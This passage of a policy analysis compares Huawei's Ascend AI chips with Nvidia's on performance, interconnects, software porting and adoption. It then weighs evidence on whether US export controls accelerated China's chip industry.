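Delivery times would show whether supply is catching up with demand, which output figures alone can't. If DeepSeek receives its 160,000 chips by the end of 2027 and new customers wait weeks instead of a year, Huang's "all the chips they need" will be much closer to the truth than it is now. His warning about exports could be tested by counting the Ascend chips running in data centers outside China. A total in the hundreds of thousands would support his view over McGuire's.

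## How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's in use

Huawei's newest chip has better specifications than Nvidia's H20, worse ones than the H200, and far worse ones than the chips Nvidia sells outside China. Its usefulness to Chinese developers also depends on how well Huawei can connect its chips and how much software the developers have to rewrite.

### One chip against another

Most of Huawei's figures come from Eric Xu's speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), which set out the company's chips through 2028. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* adds memory figures for the later chips. The table gives speeds for 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), without the shortcut that skips zeros. The last column extends the earlier example of a 70-gigabyte model, which a chip must read in full for each token it writes for a single user.

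| Chip | Available | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Time to read the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 0.3 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 17.5 ms |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 2.0 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 14.6 ms |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 4.5 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 8.8 ms |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | about 17 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 3.2 ms |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | No FP8 (0.78 at 16 bits) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 21.9 ms |
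| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 1 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 43.8 ms |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 17.5 ms |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 7.3 ms |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 4.9 ms |

Xu said a system of 384 910Cs delivers 300 petaflops, or 0.78 petaflops per chip. He didn't name the number format, but it was probably 16 bits, since the figure fits Epoch AI's rating of the chip at 0.79 of an H100. The 950 rates lower than the 910C by that measure, but it is an improvement for models that use FP8, as DeepSeek's do.

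The two versions of the 950 share a processor design but are meant for different stages of inference. A chatbot first reads the user's prompt, which mainly requires arithmetic speed because the chip processes many tokens at once. It then writes its answer, which depends more on memory bandwidth. Huawei sells the 950PR for reading prompts and the 950DT, the version with HBM, for writing answers and for training.

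The 950DT matches the H20's memory bandwidth and has more than three times its 8-bit speed. It has half the H200's speed and five-sixths of its bandwidth. Even the older 910C is five times as fast as the H20 at 16-bit arithmetic, yet Chinese companies bought $4.6 billion worth of H20s in one quarter of 2025. The H20's memory is 25% faster than the 910C's, but the convenience of CUDA and the shortage of Ascends probably mattered more to buyers.

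In September 2026, Huawei moved the 960DT forward from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), an article on the Russian hardware site ServerNews. If the chip arrives on time, it will match the H100's 8-bit speed more than four years after Nvidia began shipping that chip. But it will have more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's B300, which is less than two years older than the 960DT. On paper, Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed, if Chinese companies can make the memory.

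Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in peak arithmetic speed per chip, measured with 4-bit numbers, to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei's long-term plan is to use LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area, but the first Ascend chip to use it is not due until 2030. Nvidia plans stacked chips for 2028, made on a finer manufacturing process.

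The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT will cost about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

All of these are rated speeds, which no chip sustains in use. Independent measurements of Ascend chips are rare. Tom's Hardware reported in February 2025 that the 910C had reached about 60% of an H100's inference performance in DeepSeek's tests. That is below the 79% suggested by their rated speeds, as expected with less mature software, but the result is old and DeepSeek's engineers were unusually good at tuning chips.

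### Joining weaker chips into one machine

Nvidia's fast links connect 72 chips in a rack, and each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. Each chip can send 100 gigabytes a second outside the rack, so programmers try to keep the heaviest communication inside it.

Huawei connects far more chips in one fast network than Nvidia does. Its Atlas 900 SuperPoD, which it also offers as a cloud service called CloudMatrix 384, joins 384 910Cs across 16 racks. Each chip can send 400 gigabytes a second to any other. That is less than half the speed inside an Nvidia rack but four times the speed between Nvidia's racks, so Huawei's design helps most when a job needs more than 72 chips to work closely together. Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these systems by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based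 Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

Mixture-of-experts models suit this design well. They consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips leaves each chip with fewer weights to store and read. The chips exchange many small messages, so low latency matters more than the bandwidth of any one link.

Huawei also claims large gains for training. In his September 2026 keynote, reported by the Chinese technology site DoNews (2026), rotating chairman Wang Tao said that communication takes more than 40% of training time in clusters of ordinary servers. He cited a Huawei simulation in which 100,000 chips grouped into SuperPoDs of about 4,000 achieved 2.75 times the utilization of the same number in eight-chip servers. Eliminating communication that takes 40% of the time would make training at most 1.67 times as fast.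 A 2.75-fold gain would require communication to take about 64% of the time, so Huawei must have simulated a much slower starting point or included other improvements.

It gets harder to give every chip a fast path to every other as a machine grows. The Atlas 950 is supposed to join up to 8,192 chips, but Huawei can't build a network in which they all communicate at full speed at once. It links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full machine, and traffic between distant chips has to share links that can become congested. Huawei advertises about one terabyte a second per chip in each direction. Epoch AI points out that this is how fast a chip can send data into the network, that less may reach a distant chip, and that Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to work out how much would get through.

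The machines Huawei has shown are also smaller than the ones it announced. The Atlas 950 it displayed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, and the 8,192-chip version was due at the end of the year, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026). Huawei originally planned 15,488 chips for the Atlas 960, but the version it launched in September, the 960E, has up to 4,096 and goes on sale in the second half of 2027.

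Long connections require more parts and electricity. Copper cables carry fast signals only a short way, so Huawei uses light between racks. Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) explains that the 960E converts electrical signals to light a few centimeters from the chip. According to Huawei's press release (2026), 5,500 of the new optical parts replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. That saving is at least 134 watts per chip, or about a fifth of what an H200 uses at full power, and the new parts still use some power themselves.

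A system with more parts also fails more often. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. A company that needed three times as many equally reliable chips would have to restart about every hour. Huawei says its new optical parts double the time the 960E runs without a fault and make it available 99.8% of the time, but no customer will test that before 2027.

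### Matching one Nvidia rack

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, performs 180 petaflops at 16 bits and reads 576 terabytes a second from memory. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind some of the production estimates in the previous section, estimated in 2025 that the rack uses about 145 kilowatts and a 384-chip CloudMatrix about 559. Assuming that a smaller Huawei system would use proportionally less power, matching the Nvidia rack takes the following:

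| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 910Cs with equal arithmetic speed | 910Cs with equal memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 230 | 180 |
| 16-bit speed | 180 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 141 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 736 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Memory | 13.4 TB | 29.4 TB | 23.0 TB |
| Power | 145 kW | 335 kW | 262 kW |

For work limited by arithmetic speed, mainly training, a buyer needs 3.2 Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip, and they use 2.3 times as much electricity. For work limited by memory bandwidth, the buyer needs 2.5 Huawei chips, which use 1.8 times as much electricity but together have much more memory.

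The extra electricity is affordable. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, an additional 190 kilowatts costs about $133,000 a year, while 72 Nvidia chips at $40,000 each cost $2.9 million. This supports Huang's point that a country with plenty of power can make do with less efficient chips. Huawei's limited chip production is a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which together would equal about 1,900 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, or 135,000 Nvidia chips.

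The ratio is much worse for Huawei against Nvidia's next generation. Xu said a full Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Rubin rack that Nvidia was then planning, but the Atlas needs 8,192 chips and 160 cabinets to reach that. At the same ratio, Huawei needs about 1,220 chips and 24 cabinets to equal one Nvidia rack. The rack holds 72 Rubin chips, so each matches about 17 Ascend 950DTs in 8-bit calculations. Huawei's 1,024-chip machine, rated at one exaflop (1,000 petaflops), falls slightly short of a single Rubin rack.

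Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Chinese companies could get the same result by connecting four or ten times as many chips. That estimate overstated Nvidia's advantage for Blackwell but understates it for Rubin. It also assumes that the larger machine loses no larger a share of its speed to communication and failures than the smaller one.

### What a move from CUDA to CANN involves

The easiest part of moving a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's is changing its PyTorch code. Huawei supplies an adapter that lets PyTorch run on its Ascend chips, so a programmer may have to change only a few lines for a standard model.

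Moving PyTorch code from Nvidia to Ascend chips can require new kernels, the chip-specific routines that PyTorch calls. Huawei's CANN software includes the common ones, but developers have to rewrite any they invented or tuned by hand for Nvidia chips. A direct translation often runs slowly because Ascend chips divide arithmetic between separate matrix and vector units and move data between them differently from Nvidia's.

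The team then has to replace the software that chips use to exchange data, work out again how to split the model among the chips, and check that the results match the originals. An FP8 model needs more work because the 910C has no FP8 mode. It has to be converted to 16-bit numbers, which take twice the memory, or to 8-bit integers, which can lose accuracy.

Switching from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's is much easier for running a finished model than for training one. The model's weights no longer change, so engineers can give it the same prompts on both chips and compare the answers. They need kernels only for the calculation that produces an answer, and if a server fails, others can take over its users.

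Training also needs calculations that run backward through the model to work out how to adjust each weight. Small numerical errors can build up over weeks and ruin a model without causing an obvious fault. Thousands of chips have to work in step, so a single broken one can stop them all. An engineer may not know whether a problem lies in the model, the kernels, the network or the chips, but on Nvidia's hardware someone else has usually run into the same bug before.

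Huawei is trying to reduce this work. Xu said the 950 would add the style of parallel programming that CUDA uses, and would fetch data in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, which helps when a program needs data scattered across memory. He also promised to publish most of CANN's code by the end of 2025. Huawei (2026) said CANN supports PyTorch; Triton and TileLang, two languages for writing kernels that can run on different makers' chips; vLLM for running models; and verl for training them by trial and error.

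This makes it easier for developers to leave Nvidia, but also easier for them to leave Huawei later, since they can reuse much of their work on Triton kernels on Nvidia's chips. Huawei's own number formats, HiF8 and HiF4, make leaving harder, because developers would have to convert any model that used them before running it on other hardware. Huawei can accept having less hold over developers than Nvidia does because, as Xu said, it plans to make its money in AI from hardware.

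### DeepSeek's experience

DeepSeek has gone further with Ascend than almost any other leading developer, and its record shows the difference between inference and training. Its R1 model became hugely popular around the Lunar New Year of 2025. Huawei's cloud division switched on 1,024 Ascend 910Bs on the eve of the holiday and had installed more than 3,000 within three days, according to *华为AI芯片来时的路*, an article from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技) based on a book about Ascend. Getting good performance from them took Huawei's engineers from January until the end of April, Xu said.

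Huawei described a more polished version that June in a technical paper on CloudMatrix 384. Running R1, each 910C generated 1,943 tokens a second across all its users, with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens for each user. The paper reported that, relative to its rated arithmetic speed, the 910C generated more tokens per second than the H100 and H800 did in published results. This is good evidence that Ascend can serve a leading model efficiently. But generating tokens depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the 910C has nearly as much as an H100 despite its slower arithmetic, so dividing by arithmetic speed favors Huawei. Huawei's engineers also tuned the system for this one model.

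DeepSeek tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia chips.

The technical report for DeepSeek's later V4 model mentions both Nvidia GPUs and Ascend chips, according to 腾讯科技. This confirms that DeepSeek now supports Huawei's hardware, but not that Ascend chips were used for the main training. DeepSeek's plan to install at least 160,000 950DTs, which Huawei designed partly for training, suggests it expects better results next time.

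### Models trained on Ascend

Huawei has trained large models on its own chips. In an April 2025 paper, its researchers described Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion weights trained on 13.2 trillion tokens of text with 8,192 Ascend chips. They reported that training used more than 50% of the chips' rated speed, a share called model FLOPs utilization. Meta achieved about 40% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on Nvidia H100s.

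A month later they reported 30% for Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 chips. Such models need much more communication between chips, which helps explain the lower figure. DeepSeek and most other leading Chinese developers build models of this type.

These results show that nothing in the hardware prevents large-scale training. They are weaker evidence of what a customer can achieve, because the researchers could change the model to suit the chip and ask the people who designed the chip and CANN for help. DeepSeek failed with R2 despite having some of that help.

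In January 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu provided a more independent case when it released GLM-Image, an image generator it said it had trained entirely on Ascend chips. Zhipu has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, so it had an unusually strong reason to do without Nvidia. The model has about 16 billion weights, a small fraction of the number in Pangu Ultra MoE, so training it was a much easier test of the chips than the failed attempt to train R2.

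### Whether developers are adopting Huawei's platform

Huang's argument depends on Chinese developers building software that makes Huawei's chips attractive to others, including buyers abroad who could choose Nvidia. The evidence so far mostly shows companies adapting to Huawei's chips because they can't get enough of Nvidia's. Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers use more domestic chips than before but "still reach for Nvidia hardware when they can get it".

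Companies forced to adapt to Huawei's chips can still help make its software platform, CANN, a good one. Each company that moves a model to Ascend finds bugs and missing kernels, and Huawei can fix the bugs and add the kernels for the next company. Nvidia improved CUDA in much the same way, by working with demanding customers. Chinese developers also publish more of their methods than most American ones, so one company's fixes can help the others. Epoch AI considers this a realistic way for CANN to become competitive, though it still puts CANN years behind CUDA.

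Huawei's Chinese rivals make about half of the country's domestic AI chips, and they also ask developers to adapt to new software. Gao Linli, a senior vice-president of the chipmaker Moore Threads, said in July 2026 that developers could not be expected to adapt to each company's tools because "the cost is too high", according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). She wants one set of code to run on all Chinese chips. If the industry achieves that, Huang would still be right that Nvidia had lost Chinese developers, but they would depend less on CUDA without becoming dependent on Huawei's CANN.

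The models don't yet give Huawei an advantage, since even DeepSeek V4 also runs on Nvidia's chips. MiniMax decided to design its M4 model with Ascend and T-Head chips in mind, which is a step toward the outcome Huang fears. But designing for two Chinese chips limits how closely the model can depend on either.

Foreign developers have had little chance to choose Ascend. Huawei wants its chips to run every AI model, at home and abroad, The Straits Times reported in September. Days later, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had put its foreign sales on hold. Huawei can still rent out computing power. Its cloud division planned to offer Ascend 950 clusters to customers outside China from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).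 Those customers can also rent Nvidia's chips, so their choices will test Huang's prediction better than the choices Chinese companies make under the export controls.

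## Whether the controls sped up China's chip industry

Huang blames the export controls for helping Chinese companies as well as for Nvidia's lost sales. In Taipei in May 2025, he said that "the export control gave them the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). Chinese chipmakers have grown since 2022, but Huang is right only if they have grown more than they would have if the United States had kept selling freely, and nobody can observe that.

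His claim could also mean that the controls made China try harder, by spending more on chips and buying more Chinese ones, that they led it to produce more chips, or that they brought its chip industry closer to America's. A country that lacks the right machines can try much harder and still produce less than it would have with them. It can also produce more than before and still fall further behind.

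### Limits on chips and limits on tools

The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China, which leaves Chinese chipmakers with customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. It also restricts sales of chipmaking tools and memory, which limits how many chips those companies can make. ITIF, which prefers limits on tools coordinated with allies to broad bans on chips, argues that cutting off chip sales speeds up China's chip industry by giving Chinese companies a stronger incentive and a larger market.

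Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power and would buy 80 of them from Nvidia if they could. Suppose also that Chinese factories could make 70 units with unrestricted access to foreign tools, but only 40 under the controls.

| US policy | Demand for Chinese chips | Chinese capacity | Chinese chips made | China's total, including Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 20 | 70 | 20 | 100 |
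| Limits on chips only | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Limits on tools only | 20 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Limits on both | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With both sets of limits, Chinese chipmakers produce twice as much as they would with none, which is what Huang means by acceleration. But China ends up with less than half the computing power. The limits on tools reduce production from 70 units to 40, so they cause none of the increase.

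The numbers are invented, and real capacity is not fixed, since chipmakers with guaranteed customers build more factories. Limits on foreign tools also protect Chinese toolmakers, much as limits on Nvidia protect Huawei. The tool limits could therefore hold back Chinese chip production for some years and then help it grow.

### From a lost Nvidia sale to a better Huawei chip

Huang's argument depends on Huawei winning the sales that Nvidia loses, spending the revenue on research that produces a better chip, and using that chip to win more customers.

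The controls may not increase Huawei's chip sales, because Huawei cannot sell more chips than it can make. When it sells out, customers who can't buy from Nvidia have to wait, rent computing power abroad or try a smaller Chinese chipmaker. Huawei can still raise its prices, as it did with the 950PR this spring, so it gains from Nvidia's absence even if it sells no more chips.

Huawei's revenue and research spending are only weakly linked. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) reports that the company's research spending rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, or about 19% a year, before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Spending jumped 30% that year, then grew about 7% a year to reach 161.5 billion yuan in 2022. Research took up a larger share of revenue after the sanctions mainly because revenue had fallen.

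Huawei's 2022 research budget was about $24 billion, and its AI chips brought in an estimated $7.5 billion in 2025. If Huawei spent a fifth of that revenue on research, the total would be $1.5 billion, about 6% of the 2022 budget, so Huawei could probably have paid for Ascend's development without Nvidia's former customers. Revenue from those customers matters much more to Cambricon and Moore Threads, which have no phone or network business to support them.

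Research then has to lead to a chip that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Even a very good design will not win many more customers if SMIC and the memory maker CXMT can't supply enough parts.

Customers who port models to Huawei's chips also help improve Huawei's software. Huawei could not have bought this help while developers were free to stay on CUDA. This is the most convincing part of Huang's argument, and factory capacity limits the software improvement less than it limits chip sales.

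### China's chip policy before 2022

China adopted a national policy for its chip industry in 2014 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). The state investment fund created that year put about $20 billion into the industry in its first phase and another $28 billion in a second phase that began in 2019, according to *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service. Beijing's 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set a target for Chinese-made chips to supply 70% of the country's market by 2025.

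Chinese companies had also started developing AI chips before October 2022. Cambricon was founded in 2016. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, the same year Baidu announced Kunlun and Alibaba set up T-Head. Former Nvidia staff founded Moore Threads in 2020. The controls therefore did not create China's AI chip companies, though they may well have saved some from failing for lack of customers.

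China's drive for technological independence also has a long history. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links all 6.7 million invention patents produced in China to the scientific papers they probably drew on, and finds a long-run rise in self-reliance. The study covers every field, so chips may not have followed the same trend.

The sanctions of 2019 and 2020 are harder to interpret. Washington listed Huawei in May 2019 and SMIC in December 2020, according to the timeline in CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. In between, it cut Huawei off from TSMC. ABC News dates the Chinese industry's rush toward self-sufficiency to this period, so the rush began before the AI chip controls but was still a response to American restrictions. It therefore doesn't prove that Beijing would have pursued independence anyway. The clearest evidence on that question comes from before 2018, the year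 Washington briefly cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts.

In those early years Beijing funded the chip industry and set targets for it, but few Chinese companies wanted to buy its products. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says the government had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. Chinese toolmakers also struggled to find buyers through 2021 despite years of state support. Even in 2025, Chinese-made chips met only about 30% of the country's demand, less than half the target. The evidence is strong that Beijing wanted independence from foreign suppliers before the controls, and fairly strong that Chinese companies did not want to buy Chinese products to achieve it.

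### What changed after 2022

Several measures of China's effort to build up its chip industry rose sharply after the controls began. The first two figures for the state fund come from Bonnet and colleagues, and the toolmakers' shares come from CSIS. The last row comes from *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
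| State chip fund, by phase | $20 billion (2014), $28 billion (2019) | $47 billion (2024) |
| Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market | 10–15% (before the controls) | 25% (2024), 35% (2025) |
| Huawei's purchases of chipmaking tools | Almost none (2022) | $7.3 billion (2024) |
| Chinese share of AI chips shipped in China | 5% at most (before the controls, by Huang's count) | 41% (2025, by IDC's count) |
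| Chinese chips' share of China's AI computing power | Under 10% (2024) | 30–40% (2026, forecast) |

The fund was already growing. Its second phase was 40% larger than its first, and its third was 68% larger than its second, so the controls may have added to an existing trend.

The toolmakers' gains are better evidence for Huang, because their share stayed low through 2021 despite state support and then passed Beijing's 30% target. Chinese companies now supply 40% of the home market for tools that etch circuits and deposit thin films. But CSIS thinks the gains probably come mostly from sales to factories making older chips. The Chinese toolmaker Naura reportedly supplies 60% of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometer lines, which are several generations behind the lines that make Huawei's AI chips.

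American toolmakers told the think tank that their sales to China were often still rising, but much more slowly than if Chinese chipmakers had not been deliberately replacing American machines. This is close to direct testimony about what would have happened otherwise, although the companies giving it want looser rules.

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about making advanced chips in China, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. He said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency. Ren had good reason to sound confident in front of Xi, so the size of the network is better evidence than his optimism.

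Comparing the years before and after the controls can also mislead. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the October rule, and demand for AI chips rose enormously worldwide. Chinese chipmakers would have sold more in those years under almost any policy. Their market share is a fairer measure than their sales, but it rises automatically when the US government bans the leading seller's products.

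The same problem affects evidence that the controls worked. CSIS describes a 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022 as following the controls. But the October rule was in force for less than three months of that year, and Shanghai's lockdown and a worldwide slump in demand for phones and computers had already hurt production. Bonnet and colleagues cite data showing that China's share of world chip output then rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023. They attribute the rise to factories China had planned years before, so it doesn't support Huang's case much either.

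### What economists have measured

Economists try to get around this problem by comparing companies affected by an export control with similar unaffected companies, before and after the control took effect. If the affected companies change more, the control probably caused the difference.

The best evidence for Huang concerns an older rule, a 2007 US restriction on exports to China of products with both civilian and military uses. Officials had proposed to control 77 categories of product but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only products in the other 18.

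The affected firms' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%. Imports from other countries did not make up the loss, and total imports of those products fell by 55.4%. The firms' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, relative to the comparison group. Private firms accounted for most of the response.

Chinese companies that made the controlled products themselves responded even more strongly, with patent applications in related technologies rising by 361%. The percentage is large because they had hardly any such patents to begin with. The increase was about 0.07 applications per firm each year, or from about two a year to about nine for every 100 suppliers.

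Not all of Liu and colleagues' results held up in their checks. When they matched each affected firm with a very similar one, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. When they used a different method, only some of the patent results were significant, probably because the sample was much smaller. They also had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, which date from after the period they studied. They do not know whether the extra research led to lasting technological progress. Affected firms' sales fell by 3.4%.

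Studies of the Entity List are less favorable to Huang. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Decoupling?*, identified 182 Chinese firms on the list and compared those added between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality. Nearly all the loss occurred at firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms that already had many patents lost less, as did firms in industries closer to the American technological frontier.

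That study also found some evidence that sanctions help suppliers. Chinese firms in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned fields filed slightly more patents afterward, while firms that relied on the sanctioned fields filed fewer.

Hayakawa and Yang examined listed Chinese companies from 2015 to 2022 and found no significant change in research spending. Some earlier studies had found that listed firms did more research, but they often measured it relative to the firm's assets, which fell by about 6% in the first year. With that drop, a firm that spends 6 million yuan on research and has assets of 100 million would go from 6.0% to 6.4% without doing any more research. Government subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23%, which may explain how they kept their research going. The data follow most firms for only a year or two, so they can't rule out a later increase in research spending.

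*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses data from 2012 to 2024 on 149 firms that Washington listed under its export controls. Compared with similar unlisted firms, their revenue fell by 58% on average and their employment by 33%, with no clear increase in their risk of insolvency. The sample leaves out firms that stopped reporting. It also can't show whether some of the lost business moved to related unlisted companies, in which case the true loss would be smaller.

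Other suppliers partly replaced the American ones. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Federal Reserve study, found that sanctioned Chinese firms ended relationships with American suppliers and formed new ones with Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Non-American companies that already supplied the sanctioned firms also earned more. However, the study counts relationships, and a replacement supplier may sell a worse product.

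The studies suggest that being put on the Entity List reduced Huawei's sales and its access to foreign technology, and that the later ban on Nvidia's chips gave it customers for its substitutes. None of the studies estimates the combined effect.

### Tools from Europe and Japan

Trade data show one way the controls increased China's capacity, at least for a while. Bonnet and colleagues examined monthly exports of 32 categories of chip products from January 2017 to August 2024. The controls reduced American chip exports to China by about 21%, although this estimate barely passes a loose test of statistical significance. American exports of chipmaking tools did not change significantly.

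Other countries' exports of chipmaking tools to China rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. Exports from the European Union rose by 139% and those from Japan by 65%. Most of the increase followed the American rules of October 2022 and late 2023. Chinese chipmakers were replacing American machines and buying ahead of restrictions they expected from the Netherlands and Japan.

Chinese factories bought more foreign machines because of the controls, and many of those machines will run for years. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the tool controls only held China back. But the trade data do not separate the tools needed for AI chips from those for ordinary chips, and they end before Washington's much broader rules of December 2024. Purchases also rose partly because of the gap between American and allied controls, so the increase is poor evidence of what the controls would do if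 every toolmaking country applied them at once.

The extra chips have mostly stayed in China. Chinese exports of the affected kinds of chip fell by about 18%, which Bonnet and colleagues take to mean that domestic buyers bought the new production. That fits Huang's account of a protected home market better than his warning that Huawei is about to flood the rest of the world.

### Whether Beijing would have closed the market anyway

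Beijing could protect Huawei without US export controls. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told Chinese telecoms operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027, and in 2026 Beijing kept out Nvidia's H200 after Washington had licensed it. If Beijing would eventually have restricted Nvidia anyway, the controls changed only when Huawei gained that protection.

The timing could matter a lot, however. From 2014 to 2022 Beijing had the same ambition but did not force Chinese companies to stop using Nvidia's chips, which would have badly disrupted their AI businesses. The American controls caused much of that disruption instead, and gave managers who did not care about self-reliance a reason to try Huawei's Ascend chips. Subsidies and targets probably would not have persuaded them so quickly.

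Defenders of the controls have a stronger case on chipmaking tools. SMIC could already make 7-nanometer chips in 2022. CSIS thinks the controls sped up China's drive for independence, but it accepts that the tool controls have effectively kept China from going much further than 7 nanometers. In roughly the same years, TSMC moved from 5-nanometer to 2-nanometer production. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, cites reports of equipment shortages, bottlenecks and low yields at Chinese chipmakers.

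This advantage may not last. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers, using parts from older ASML machines. If Chinese companies can turn it into a product, the controls will have created a competitor to ASML as well as to Nvidia. But turning such a machine into a product usually takes a long time. ASML shipped its first EUV test machines in 2006, and chipmakers did not use EUV in mass production until about 2018. Chinese engineers may need less time because they know that the technology works, which ASML's engineers did not. They would still have to match the mirrors and light sources that ASML's suppliers took decades to develop.

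### Effort, output and the gap

There is strong evidence that the controls raised China's effort. Chinese chipmakers bought more tools at home and from countries other than the United States, AI companies began moving their software to Chinese chips, and the studies of the 2007 rule show a similar response. Beijing already had these ambitions before the controls, but the cooperation of Chinese chip customers was largely new. The latest American rule seems to be having the same effect. Analysts told Kok and colleagues that November's limits on renting chips abroad would make Chinese chips a priority rather than a back-up plan.

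The controls probably also raised China's output of AI chips, though this is less certain. If Nvidia had been free to sell its best products in China, Huawei would probably not have found buyers for 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, though many of those chips relied on stockpiled foreign parts. Huawei would have made even more chips if the United States had restricted Nvidia's sales but not exports of chipmaking tools and memory. Overall, the controls may therefore have raised China's output above its level under free trade while keeping it well below what Chinese chipmakers could have sold when protected from Nvidia's competition.

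There is little evidence that the controls narrowed the gap with the United States. By the companies' published specifications, Huawei was ahead in 2019, when its Ascend 910 performed 256 trillion 16-bit operations a second and Nvidia's V100 performed 125 trillion. Huawei then lost access to TSMC, which had made the Ascend 910, and by 2022 Nvidia's best chip was almost four times as fast as Huawei's. The ratio fell to about three in 2025, when Huawei put two dies in the 910C. In late 2026, one of Nvidia's Rubin chips does as much 8-bit arithmetic as 17 of Huawei's newest chips. The gap changes with each product launch, but it is much wider than before the sanctions.

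The gap in total production is even larger. On Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. If China had bought three million H200s this year, the number McGuire assumed, Nvidia's remaining output would be about five times China's combined supply of H200s and Huawei chips. Even if those sales had driven Huawei out of AI chips, the ratio would be about 7 to 1. In the short run, selling chips would have narrowed the gap in computing power far more than protecting Huawei has.

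*The Economics of Compute Export Controls* cites a more dramatic estimate from the Institute for Progress. The institute puts the American advantage in AI computing power produced in 2026 at 21 to 49 times without chip exports, and at as little as 1.2 times if China could buy H200s without restriction. The lower figure looks like an extreme case, because on Epoch AI's production figures China would have to buy about 10 million H200s to reach it, three times the number of chips in the licence applications Washington received. The essay also points out that nobody has worked out how such sales would affect Huawei's later growth.

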